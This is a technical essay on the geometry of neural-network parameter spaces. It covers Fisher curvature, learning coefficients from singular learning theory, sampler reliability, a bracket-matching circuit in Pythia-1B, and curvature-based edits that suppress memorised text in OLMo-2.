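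The Fisher eigenvalues depend on the parametrisation. Matveev and colleagues show that rescaling the parameters preserves the Fisher matrix's rank but generally changes its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. The rank would be a useful invariant if networks had a clear gap between zero and nonzero eigenvalues, but the eigenvalues fall smoothly towards zero. The number of sensitive directions therefore depends on a cutoff, which itself depends on the coordinates.

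Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) give a more general reply in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*. Curvature depends on units only because people leave out the rule they use to measure length. If we convert $G$, the matrix that defines length, along with everything else, the eigenvalues of $G^{-1}H$ stay the same in any coordinates. This holds for any definition of length, including the Euclidean one. It solves the hertz and kilohertz problem, where one model has two descriptions. But $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ are different points in the same coordinates, and with Euclidean length their curvatures remain 4 and 200. Kristiadi and colleagues explicitly leave such symmetries to future work.

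*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses the Fisher matrix $F$ as $G$ to define a measure of sharpness that function-preserving changes to the parameters don't affect. But this choice can't separate stiff from sloppy directions for the behavioural loss. If the loss is the KL divergence, $H$ and $F$ are the same matrix, so $G^{-1}H$ is the identity. Every direction is then equally sensitive, because every step of Fisher length 1 changes the outputs by the same amount. Stiff and sloppy directions exist only relative to a second measure of length, which defines equal steps in the parameters.

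The Fisher matrix of a large network has zero eigenvalues, so $F^{-1}$ does not exist. Kristiadi and colleagues note that practitioners usually add a small constant to the diagonal, which makes the matrix invertible but means that it no longer measures only changes in the outputs. The constant adds a small contribution from Euclidean length, so the measurement again depends on the choice of coordinates.

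We therefore have to choose how to measure a step in the parameters. Systems biologists often use the logarithm of each parameter, as *Sloppy models can be identifiable* does, so that a step means a percentage change. This works for $f(x) = abx$ with positive weights, where the largest curvature becomes 4 everywhere on the curve $ab = 1$. Logarithms suit rate constants, which are always positive, but a network's weights can be zero or negative. In attention heads, the redundant changes also mix weights instead of just rescaling them.

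The objection that Euclidean length is an arbitrary choice is weaker for networks trained with weight decay. Among points with $ab = 1$, weight decay favours $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, which have the smallest sum of squares and also the lowest top curvature. Someone comparing the spectra of two networks could first replace each with the equivalent network that has the smallest sum of squared weights. This would remove the factor of 50 between $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$, because both would end up at the same point.

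## Counting how many parameters the behaviour fixes

A Hessian has as many eigenvalues as the network has parameters, but a single number would be a more useful measure of how much there is to explain. An obvious candidate is the Hessian's rank, which is the number of independent directions with nonzero curvature. This works for $f(x) = abx$ at $(1,1)$, where the rank is 1 and the behaviour fixes only the product $ab$.

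Counting by rank fails at $(0,0)$, where the network outputs zero. The behavioural loss is proportional to $a^2b^2$, so its second derivatives all vanish there and the rank is 0. This wrongly implies that both weights are free, when setting both to 1 changes the function from zero to $f(x) = x$. In a sloppy model, the rank can also be too high to be useful, because it counts many directions that have a negligible effect on the behaviour.

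### Volume instead of curvature

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, count by volume. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the parameter vectors near $\theta^*$ whose loss is less than $\varepsilon$ above its minimum. For small $\varepsilon$,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\big)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, $m$ is a positive integer called the multiplicity, and $C$ is a constant. When $m = 1$, halving the permitted loss divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so it takes $\lambda$ more bits to specify a parameter vector that meets the stricter limit. A low coefficient means the volume shrinks slowly and the network has a lot of redundancy.

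If the loss is quadratic, each direction with positive curvature permits a step proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and so adds 1/2 to the exponent, while a free direction adds nothing. The coefficient is then half the rank of the Hessian. The two part ways when the loss is flatter than a parabola or when sets of equivalent parameters cross:

| Loss | Where the loss is below $\varepsilon$ | Volume | $\lambda$ | Half the Hessian rank at the origin |
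|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(u+v)^2$ | a strip along the line $u = -v$ | proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | between $-\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 | 0 |
| $u^2v^2$ | a cross along both axes | roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | 1/2 | 0 |

The last case takes a short calculation. In the square where $u$ and $v$ both run from −1 to 1, the loss is below $\varepsilon$ where $|uv| < \sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The area of this region is

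$$4\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \int_{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}^{1} \frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{u}\,du\right) = 4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\Big(1 + \tfrac12 \log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

The exponent is 1/2 and the multiplicity is 2. Cutting $\varepsilon$ from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$ shrinks the area by a factor of about 7, whereas $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ alone would shrink it by a factor of 10. The toy network therefore has the same coefficient at $(0,0)$ as at $(1,1)$, but the area is slightly larger at the crossing.

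*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which this loss comes from two parts that back each other up. The function $f(a,b) = a + b - ab$ equals 1 at $(1,1)$. Setting either parameter to zero leaves the output at 1, and setting both to zero makes it 0. With $u = a-1$ and $v = b-1$, the squared error is $u^2v^2$. Each parameter has coefficient 0 when the other is fixed at 1, but the pair has 1/2, so adding the separate coefficients gives too low a value. For $(u+v)^2$ the sum is too high, because each parameter alone has 1/2 and so does the pair. In general, a network's coefficient is not the sum of the coefficients of its parts.

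The coefficient also avoids the problem that Dinh and colleagues raised about curvature. The strip of low loss is about seven times narrower at $(10, 0.1)$ than at $(1,1)$, but this factor is the same at every small tolerance, so $C$ changes and the exponent stays at 1/2. Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth change of parameters with a smooth inverse preserves $\lambda$.

Exact values are hard to derive for nonlinear networks. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, manage it for networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. A neuron with $d$ incoming and $p$ outgoing weights has one rescaling that changes nothing, so it contributes at most $d+p-1$ fixed parameters. Each output is a quadratic form in the inputs, with $d(d+1)/2$ coefficients, which sets a ceiling. For a typical solution with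 $K$ neurons, and barring some exceptional architectures,

$$2\lambda = \min\Big(K(d+p-1),\; p\,\tfrac{d(d+1)}{2}\Big).$$

A network with four inputs, two outputs and three hidden neurons has 18 weights, and its behaviour fixes 15 parameters. With four or more hidden neurons, the behaviour always fixes 20, so a network with ten hidden neurons and 60 weights has 40 redundant parameters.

### What the theory predicts about learning

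The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter vectors give the same predictions. The theory describes a Bayesian learner. Such a learner starts with a prior probability for every parameter vector and, after seeing $n$ examples, multiplies it by the probability that the vector assigned to those examples. The result is the posterior. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, restate the central result for the region around a solution $\theta^*$ with average loss $L_n(\theta^*)$ on the examples. Apart from smaller terms and a constant shared by all regions,

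$$-\log(\text{posterior probability}) \approx n L_n(\theta^*) + \lambda \log n .$$

If two solutions fit equally well and their coefficients differ by 1, the posterior favours the one with the lower coefficient by a factor of roughly $n$. With enough data, it favours the better fit even if that solution has a higher coefficient, because the effect of the loss grows with $n$ and the effect of the coefficient grows only with $\log n$. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.001 nats lower per example but a coefficient 100 higher. Ignoring the smaller terms, the posterior favours the less accurate solution until about 1.4 million examples. The theory also links lower coefficients to lower expected error on new data.

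These results assume many independent examples, a loss that is an analytic function of the parameters, and a prior that does not rule out the solutions in question. They also concern the training loss, and Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the coefficient can be higher for the behavioural loss, because different functions may have equal training loss.

The largest gap is that engineers train networks by gradient descent, not by Bayesian updating. Wang and Murfet call the step from one to the other a hypothesis. Cullen and colleagues make the gap precise for grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but handles new data well only after much longer training. The number of examples stays fixed, so the theory can rank the memorising and generalising solutions but cannot predict when training will move between them. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*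 (2026) supplies part of a theory of that movement. With a fixed data set, a small learning rate and equal random noise in all directions, it finds a pull towards the more singular regions among the exact minima. The noise in ordinary training is not equal in all directions, so this result does not settle how ordinary training moves between solutions.

Experiments mostly agree with the hypothesis. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum. Each change lowered the estimated coefficient and raised test accuracy, even though most runs reached zero training loss. Wang and Murfet trained transformers to classify bracket sequences, using data that two rules fit perfectly. One rule requires the brackets to nest correctly, while the other requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Changing the training data to raise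 one rule's coefficient shifted the share of retrained networks that learned each rule. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation, although new data can also affect training in ways unrelated to the coefficient.

### Counting at a finite tolerance

The theory lets $\varepsilon$ go to zero because a Bayesian learner with unlimited data ends up only at the minimum. An interpreter has a different aim. Trained networks contain small imperfections that nobody needs to explain, and the exact coefficient counts a parameter with a minute quadratic effect as fully as one with a large effect. Bushnaq and colleagues, in the paper that introduced the behavioural loss, therefore keep $\varepsilon$ finite and use the slope of the volume at that tolerance:

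$$\lambda(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon\,\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\log V(\varepsilon), \qquad N_{\mathrm{eff}}(\varepsilon) = 2\lambda_B(\varepsilon).$$

Here $\lambda_B$ is the slope for the behavioural loss and $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the effective parameter count. Bushnaq and colleagues conjecture that a description of the network with all redundancy removed would need $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ numbers.

Their example is the loss $L(w) = c^2w^2 + w^4$ with small $c$. The two terms are equal when $w = c$, where the loss is $2c^4$. Well below that loss the quadratic term dominates, so $V \approx 2\sqrt{\varepsilon}/c$ and the slope is 1/2. Well above it the quartic term dominates, so $V \approx 2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and the slope is 1/4. The crossover therefore lies at $\varepsilon$ near $c^4$, not near $c^{1/4}$ as the paper prints. If $w$ is the edge of the permitted interval, the slope is exactly

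$$\lambda(\varepsilon) = \frac{c^2 + w^2}{2c^2 + 4w^2}.$$

For $c = 0.1$ this gives almost 1/2 at $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, 1/3 at $\varepsilon = 0.0002$ and almost 1/4 at $\varepsilon = 1$. The parameter therefore counts as about one parameter at the finest of these tolerances and about half a parameter at the coarsest.

The count depends on the size of the neighbourhood under study as well as on the tolerance. If the parameters can move without limit, a purely quadratic loss has slope 1/2 per direction at every $\varepsilon$, so no direction drops out. A direction drops out only when the permitted step is longer than the neighbourhood's radius. In the earlier example with curvatures of 100 and 0.0001, the permitted step in the insensitive direction was 10, so that direction is free within a radius of 1 and fixed within a radius of 100. An effective parameter count must therefore come with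 a statement of how far the parameters could move and in what units. This makes the count depend on the choice of coordinates, unlike the exact coefficient.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions by trying points on a grid. Lau and colleagues instead draw parameter vectors at random near $\theta^*$, with probability density proportional to

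$$\exp\!\Big(-\tau L(\theta) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta - \theta^*\|^2\Big),$$

and compute

$$\hat\lambda = \tau\,\big(\text{average } L(\theta) - L(\theta^*)\big).$$

The inverse temperature $\tau$ penalises high loss, and $\gamma$ keeps the draws close to the original. We can see why this gives the coefficient by ignoring $\gamma$. With a quadratic loss in one direction, the draws follow a bell curve and their average loss is $1/(2\tau)$, so the estimate is 1/2. With the loss $w^4$, the average is $1/(4\tau)$ and the estimate is 1/4. A free direction adds no loss, so it adds nothing to the estimate.

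Losses far above $1/\tau$ are rare among the draws, so $1/\tau$ acts as the tolerance. Lau and colleagues set $\tau = n/\log n$, as the theory recommends. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, show theoretically that estimates for language models are insensitive to patterns in the data below a certain threshold, and they describe the inverse temperature as a dial for resolution. In practice, then, the method yields a count at finite tolerance whether or not the researcher wanted one. With $\gamma$ included, a quadratic loss with curvatures $\mu_i$ gives

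$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_i \frac{\tau\mu_i}{\tau\mu_i + \gamma}.$$

With curvatures of 100 and 0.0001 and $\gamma = 1$, doubling the estimate gives 1.09 fixed parameters at $\tau = 1{,}000$ and 1.99 at $\tau = 1{,}000{,}000$.

Researchers usually make the draws with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the parameters slightly down the gradient of the loss on a small batch, pulls them slightly back towards $\theta^*$ and adds random noise. A step takes about as much computation as a training step. Lau and colleagues checked the results on deep linear networks, which multiply several matrices without nonlinear functions in between. Mathematicians have derived exact coefficients for these networks, and the estimates were accurate up to 100 million parameters. No exact value is available for the image classifier, so they compare its estimates only with one another.

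Accuracy on linear networks does not guarantee accuracy elsewhere, and the method can fail even on linear networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that existing proofs that SGLD converges limit how fast the gradient may grow with distance, and linear networks with more than one layer violate this limit. When they tested five samplers on such networks, the step sizes at which plain SGLD was accurate on average also made many of its runs diverge. SGLD's estimates were consistently too low at the most redundant solutions. On a small language model, it could return plausible but wrong values without warning. A variant that adapts its steps to each parameter worked over a wider range of step sizes and failed visibly when they were too large.

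The method can give impossible estimates. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) applied it to one small network. With settings tuned on another network, the estimate for the whole model was 157 ± 57. The estimate for a single dead neuron was negative, which a true coefficient cannot be. One known cause of negative estimates is starting from a point that is not a minimum, because the sampler can then find parameters with lower loss. Using the behavioural loss removes this cause. Scherlis and Belrose avoid SGLD by estimating the local volume directly, at a stated KL divergence, from a small number of samples.

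### The bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues tested whether such measurements correspond to what the parts of a real language model do. They used Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters and 154 publicly released training checkpoints. Its 16 layers each have eight attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components. The task was to continue nested sequences of four bracket types, in which each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. At positions where the next token was a closing bracket, the final model ranked the correct one first among all tokens 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal there too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

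They first identified a circuit by intervention, without using any geometry. They removed components, restored them selectively, and traced which ones passed information to which. They found 26 components in five stages, which encode the token, update a record of open brackets, read off the required type, convert it to a closing bracket, and shape the final prediction. Deleting the subspace that held the record of open brackets cut accuracy on fresh sequences from 61.4% to 14.8%, while deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at about 60%. The circuit is therefore a fairly solid standard of comparison.

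#### Samplers that leave the region

To study the geometry, Ji and colleagues varied one component at a time and measured the KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions. They accepted a change only if the divergence stayed within 0.02 nats, accuracy moved by at most 2 percentage points, and a few similar conditions held.

With settings close to standard ones, none of 48 SGLD runs ended inside the region, and the typical run moved the weights by about three times their usual size or more. At the final checkpoint, an earlier set of runs with weaker localisation raised the whole model's loss on closing brackets from 1.4 nats to 10.6. Noise alone, with the loss gradient switched off, raised it to 11.6. Estimates from runs that leave the region, and other measurements built on the same draws, such as the loss kernel, describe networks that behave differently from the one under study. A pull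 strong enough to keep the draws inside the region made the loss gradient negligible, so the draws reflected only the pull and the noise. Ji and colleagues therefore drew random changes directly, discarded those outside the region, and computed the spectrum of the Fisher information matrix for every component at every checkpoint.

Inside the region, curvature accounted for almost all of the estimate. At a fairly fine tolerance, the correction for terms beyond the quadratic was typically 0.03%. Cases such as $w^4$, which make the learning coefficient differ from a count of curvatures, therefore made hardly any measurable difference here. The count did not settle at a particular value, since each tenfold increase in $\tau$ multiplied it by about four over the main range and by more beyond that. As with other sloppy models, there is no natural answer to how many parameters a component's behaviour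 fixes.

#### Geometry and causal effect

Ji and colleagues then compared the geometry with the effect of ablating each component, measured as the KL divergence after setting its output to zero. Their main geometric measure was the Fisher trace, half the sum of the Fisher eigenvalues, which gives the average damage from small random changes of a given size. For each component, they calculated the partial rank correlation between changes in the trace and changes in the ablation effect from one checkpoint to the next, controlling for the model's loss, weight size and training step. The median correlation was 0.51, and 97% of components had a positive correlation.

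Much of this agreement comes from a trend common to the whole model. Pairing each component's trace with the median ablation effect of all components gave 0.50, almost the same value, while pairing it with the effect of another component chosen at random gave 0.26. Agreement was only slightly higher for the circuit's components (0.56) than for the others (0.49). A rise in one component's trace is therefore weak evidence that this component has acquired a function.

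The count of fixed directions at a fine tolerance was more specific, as its changes correlated at 0.40 with a component's own ablation effect and at 0.13 with the median effect. But the relation was close to zero in the circuit, at 0.09, compared with 0.47 elsewhere. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by having a larger effect along directions that the behaviour already fixes, which raises the trace but not the count. Their best predictor was the curvature when a component's whole output is scaled up or down, which correlated at 0.97 with changes in the ablation effect. That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because ablation is the same scaling taken to zero.

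At the final checkpoint, learning coefficients estimated with a more careful sampler ranked the 144 components much as ablation did, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, but that test had only 177 closing brackets, and Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit on such text. Measuring all weight changes in the same absolute units, rather than relative to typical weight size, and changing their scale raised the correlations to 0.86 and 0.56. The choice of coordinates thus affects the result as much as the choice of text does.

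The geometry can miss redundancy between heads. Removing all eight heads of the first layer does far more damage than the sum of removing each alone, because the remaining heads can compensate when only one is removed. Over training, changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the summed damage from single removals, but only 0.03 with changes in the damage from joint removal. At the end of training, the heads' joint coefficient was 3.90, against 4.14 for the heads measured separately. This small deficit is a sign of overlap of the $(u+v)^2$ kind, in which several parameters constrain the same output.

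### What an interpreter can learn from the count

If the conjecture of Bushnaq and colleagues holds, the effective parameter count gives the length of the shortest complete description of a network at a chosen tolerance. An account that uses far fewer numbers has probably left something out, and one that uses far more is describing redundancy. The count can also reveal parts of the network that share constraints, as in Pythia's first layer, and a sudden change in it during training can indicate a checkpoint worth examining.

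The coefficient cannot rank parts of a network by importance. In the function $f(x) = swx$, where $s$ is a fixed nonzero factor, the behaviour fixes the single parameter $w$, so the exact coefficient is 1/2 for every value of $s$. But setting $w$ to zero does great damage if $s$ is large and almost none if $s$ is small.

The count also doesn't identify the computation. The functions $f(x) = wx$ at $w = 1$ and at $w = -1$ have the same coefficient but opposite outputs. In Wang and Murfet's experiment, a lower coefficient would show that one solution is less tightly constrained than the other, but not whether it checks nesting or only compares totals. The evidence that Pythia's components keep a record of open brackets likewise came from deleting that record and seeing that the predictions failed.

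## What the insensitive directions contain

The Fisher spectrum, the effective parameter count and the local learning coefficient all depend on a loss averaged over inputs. A direction along which this average barely changes may matter slightly for every input or a great deal for a few, so an interpreter cannot safely ignore it. If the average curvature is exactly zero, though, the curvature is zero on every input in the sample.

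### Averages and single inputs

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, and the loss on each has curvature 100 along a private direction that affects no other input. The network also has one shared direction, with curvature 1 on every input. The average curvature is 100/1,000 = 0.1 along each private direction and 1 along the shared one. Ranking by average curvature puts the shared direction first, although each private direction has 100 times as much curvature on the one input it affects.

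A step of 0.3 along the shared direction raises the loss on every input by 0.045 nats. The same step along a private direction raises the average loss by only 0.0045 nats, but the whole increase falls on one input, whose loss rises by 4.5 nats, enough to cut the probability of a correct next token from 90% to 1%. A limit on the average does not prevent this, because the 0.01 nats that Scherlis and Belrose used allows a total of 10 nats over 1,000 inputs, all of which can fall on a single input.

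Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, make the same argument with the Fisher matrix, which is an average of one matrix per input:

$$F = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} F_x .$$

Directions that many inputs share add up in this sum, while a direction that only one input uses shrinks by a factor of about $1/|\mathcal{D}|$. They also give a way to tell the two apart. If input $i$ has curvature $c_i$ along a direction, the participation ratio

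$$\Psi = \frac{\big(\sum_i c_i\big)^2}{n\sum_i c_i^2}$$

measures what fraction of the $n$ inputs contribute to the average. It is 0.001 for a private direction in the example and 1 for the shared one. A direction with curvature 0.1 on every input has the same average as a private direction, but its participation ratio is also 1.

This averaging explains how memorisation can be linked to both high and low curvature. Earlier studies found that the loss on individual memorised examples has unusually high curvature, because a small disturbance is enough to break an exact memory. The directions that hold such memories should look flat when curvature is averaged over many examples. Curvature on a single example is also an unreliable sign of memorisation, at least when it is measured with respect to the input instead of the weights. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion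 Models* (2026) reports that average curvature in image generators tracks how much a model memorises overall, but that a single image's curvature does not predict how often the model copies it.

Much of what a network learns late in training may lie in flat directions, which a ranking by curvature puts near the bottom. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) found that the gradient soon comes to lie mostly in the few directions where the training loss curves most. But when *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) restricted the updates of small image classifiers to those directions, the loss stopped falling, whereas with updates restricted to the remaining, flatter directions, it fell just as in ordinary training. *BSFA* (2025) found that the size of the updates in flat directions largely sets the speed of learning,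 while the size of those in sharply curved directions mainly affects stability.

### K-FAC

To test what the flat directions of a language model contain, one first has to find them, and the exact Fisher matrix is too large. Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (K-FAC) approximates it for one weight matrix $W$ at a time. Let $a$ be the activations entering $W$ and $g$ the gradient on its output side. The gradient with respect to the weight $W_{ij}$ is then $g_i a_j$, so each entry of the Fisher matrix is the average of a product of two $g$'s and two $a$'s. K-FAC replaces the average of the product by a product of averages:

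$$\mathbb{E}[g_i g_k\, a_j a_l] \approx \mathbb{E}[g_i g_k]\;\mathbb{E}[a_j a_l].$$

This approximation is exact if the products of gradients are uncorrelated with the products of activations. It requires storing only two small matrices, $S = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$ and $A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$. *CrispEdit* (2026) reports that this reduces memory from the order of $d_{\text{in}}^2 d_{\text{out}}^2$ to $d_{\text{in}}^2 + d_{\text{out}}^2$. For a matrix that maps 768 numbers to 3,072 neurons, that is about 10 million entries instead of 5.6 trillion.

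If $u_i$ is an eigenvector of $S$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, and $v_j$ is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu_j$, then the weight-space direction $u_i v_j^\top$ is an eigenvector of the approximate curvature, with eigenvalue $\lambda_i\mu_j$. Changing the weights in this direction moves the layer's output along $u_i$ whenever the incoming activations have a component along $v_j$. The direction is flat if the activations have only a small component along $v_j$ on average, if the final predictions depend little on the output along $u_i$, or both.

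### Removing the flattest parts of a language model

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used K-FAC to edit OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They collected $A$ and $S$ from about 20 million tokens of that data. Next they wrote each weight matrix as a sum over the new directions,

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j ,$$

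and ranked the terms by $\lambda_i\mu_j$. Starting from the top, they kept terms until these held 60% of the total curvature, and set the other coefficients to zero. With eigenvalues of 10 and 1 on each side, for example, the four products are 100, 10, 10 and 1, so the rule keeps only the first term. The size of $C_{ij}$ plays no part in the ranking, although the second-order estimate of the damage from removing a term is $\tfrac12\lambda_i\mu_j C_{ij}^2$.

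In three of the model's 32 MLP layers, they applied the edit to the two matrices that read from the residual stream. To measure recitation, they gave the model 64 tokens of a passage it had memorised and checked whether it continued with the exact next 48. They also tested famous quotations, which they had not used to tune the edit. They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, which takes a list of passages to forget and learns which individual weights to switch off, and with a simpler edit that removes the smallest singular values of the weight matrices in one layer.

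| Edit | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The K-FAC edit affected the model's abilities very unevenly:

| Task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
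| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

The mathematical errors were often calculation mistakes. In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as the original had, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On a harder benchmark, its score on mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science questions stayed at about 26%. Its recall of common facts, such as a country's largest city, was almost unchanged, but its accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% relative to the original.

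These results are a strong reason not to ignore flat directions. An account of OLMo-2 based only on the directions with the highest average curvature would cover much of its logical reasoning but miss part of how it does arithmetic and recalls rare facts. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary of the study by the researchers' employer, Goodfire, compares the model's reliance on flat directions for arithmetic to people's use of memorised multiplication tables.

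As a group, however, the removed terms were not negligible. They held up to 40% of the total curvature of each edited matrix, and the rise in perplexity corresponds to an increase in loss of about 0.18 nats per token. Similarly, each of the 1,000 private directions in the earlier example has an average curvature of only 0.1, but their curvatures sum to 100, compared with 1 for the shared direction. Someone interpreting the weights who discards thousands of directions because removing each one seems harmless may discard most of what the network has learned about particular inputs.

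#### Whether curvature is the right way to sort

In the unedited model, memorised passages activated the flattest half of the directions at the input to one MLP layer 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly. In the three edited layers, arithmetic problems resembled memorised text in this respect, and questions with the source text supplied resembled ordinary text. The edit damaged the tasks in roughly the order expected from these measurements. This is some evidence against the alternative explanation that any damage of this size would hurt arithmetic and recitation more than other tasks, because one wrong token spoils the answer.

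The singular-value edit poses a bigger problem for the theory because it uses no information about curvature, yet in the 7B model it suppressed recitation about as well as K-FAC at a slightly lower perplexity. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a matrix's largest singular directions may line up with the directions in which its inputs are strongest, but they did not test this directly. K-FAC did better in two other comparisons. In a 1B version of the model, the share of quotations recited fell to 28% with K-FAC and 40% with the singular-value edit. In an image classifier trained with 10% wrong labels, both edits cut the share of wrong labels reproduced from 82% to 3.5%, but K-FAC restored the true label for 67% of those images and the singular-value edit for 59%. K-FAC also raised accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%, while the singular-value edit raised it only to 67.8%. Curvature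 is therefore useful for sorting weights, but the 7B result does not show that it is the only way or the best way to sort them.

Merullo and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They do not claim to have erased any memory, and expect that further training could bring memorised text back. Just shifting where the prompt begins doubled the average length of exact recitation, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They needed examples of memorised text to choose which layers to edit, though not to compute the curvature. Their approximation of the curvature is also least reliable for the smallest eigenvalues. Most importantly for interpretation, they cannot say why arithmetic depends on flat directions. These directions may hold memorised sums, or they may equally hold a precise and sophisticated mechanism that the model seldom uses.

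#### The effect of layer and data

Bernstein and colleagues repeated the test in a small image classifier with exact Fisher matrices for each layer, so errors in K-FAC cannot explain their results. They added 500 noise images with random labels to the training set. The network could learn these labels only by memorising them. When they kept just the top 45 or so Fisher directions of the first layer, accuracy on real images was close to its maximum, but the network classified fewer than 30% of the noise images correctly. In the last layer, accuracy on real and noise images rose together as they kept more directions.

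The inputs used to compute the Fisher matrix also mattered. In another experiment, 10% of the training images had wrong labels. When the researchers computed the matrix on correctly labelled images only, the top directions in one late layer separated real learning from memorised errors well. Including the mislabelled images weakened the separation in that layer and removed it almost entirely when the researchers edited all layers together. A direction that the network uses for memorised examples can therefore look flat because the sample contains few or none of them.

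They also trained small transformers to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. When training included too few distinct problems, the models first learned a general method, then partly lost it as they memorised the training problems. Restricting one MLP layer to its top Fisher directions improved performance on new problems and closed about half the gap to the model's best performance during training. The same edit to an attention layer only made performance worse. Flat directions can thus hold content that makes a model worse at new problems, as well as content it needs for rare facts.

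This matters for engineers who assume they can safely change a model along flat directions. *CrispEdit* restricts edits to directions of low K-FAC curvature to preserve the model's existing abilities. This protects only the abilities covered by the data used to estimate the curvature, and the OLMo results suggest that rare facts and exact calculation are most at risk.

### Inputs that respond to the same changes

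Instead of averaging over inputs, one can ask which inputs a given change to the parameters affects together. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, do this by sampling parameter vectors $w$ near the trained one, as in estimates of the local learning coefficient, and recording the loss $\ell(z; w)$ on each input $z$. The loss kernel is the covariance of two inputs' losses over these draws:

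$$K(z, z') = \operatorname{Cov}_w\big[\ell(z; w),\, \ell(z'; w)\big].$$

The covariance is positive if the same parameter changes raise the loss on both inputs, and zero if the two losses depend on separate parameters that vary independently. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two losses' standard deviations gives a correlation between −1 and 1.

The kernel and average curvature can lead to opposite conclusions about a network. In the example of 1,000 inputs, suppose the draws vary equally and independently in every direction, following a bell curve. Any two inputs share one direction with curvature 1, but each also has a private direction with curvature 100. The private directions cause most of the variation in loss, so the correlation between the two inputs' losses is only about 0.0001. The kernel therefore suggests that the network handles almost every input separately, even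 though average curvature shows one main shared direction.

Adam and colleagues first tried the method on a two-layer transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. They computed the kernel for 10,000 problems, half of each kind, and drew a map that places problems with correlated losses close together. Addition and division formed separate clusters, with a small third cluster for the trivial divisions of zero. Covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero, while those between problems of the same kind were much larger.

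This would be expected if the network used separate mechanisms for the two tasks, but the researchers do not know its internal workings well enough to confirm that it does. They also gave each operation its own input vocabulary, so the two tasks had to use different embedding weights. The test shows that the kernel can recover a division between tasks, but not that it would find one in a network whose tasks share most of their inputs.

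For an image classifier with 1,000 categories, the method produced a map that separated animals from objects and gave dogs, primates and birds their own regions. These groupings broadly matched an existing hierarchy of the categories. An untrained network showed no such structure, and the broadest divisions appeared first during training.

The kernel shows only correlation, and its values depend on how tightly the sampler holds the draws near the original parameters. Ji and colleagues found that standard samplers left the neighbourhood of Pythia-1B, which is a serious concern for any application of the method to language models. The method also groups inputs, not weights, so other tools, such as ablating parameter components, are needed to find what each group relies on.

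### Neural thickets

If flat directions matter a great deal for particular inputs, a random change to the weights might barely affect a model's average performance but change its performance on individual tasks. Gan and Isola (2026) report in *Neural Thickets* that these changes are often improvements. They added random noise to all the weights of pretrained language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and measured the share of altered models that beat the original on a given task. This share grew with model size. The altered models tended to improve on one task and get worse on others, and this tendency was also stronger in larger models.

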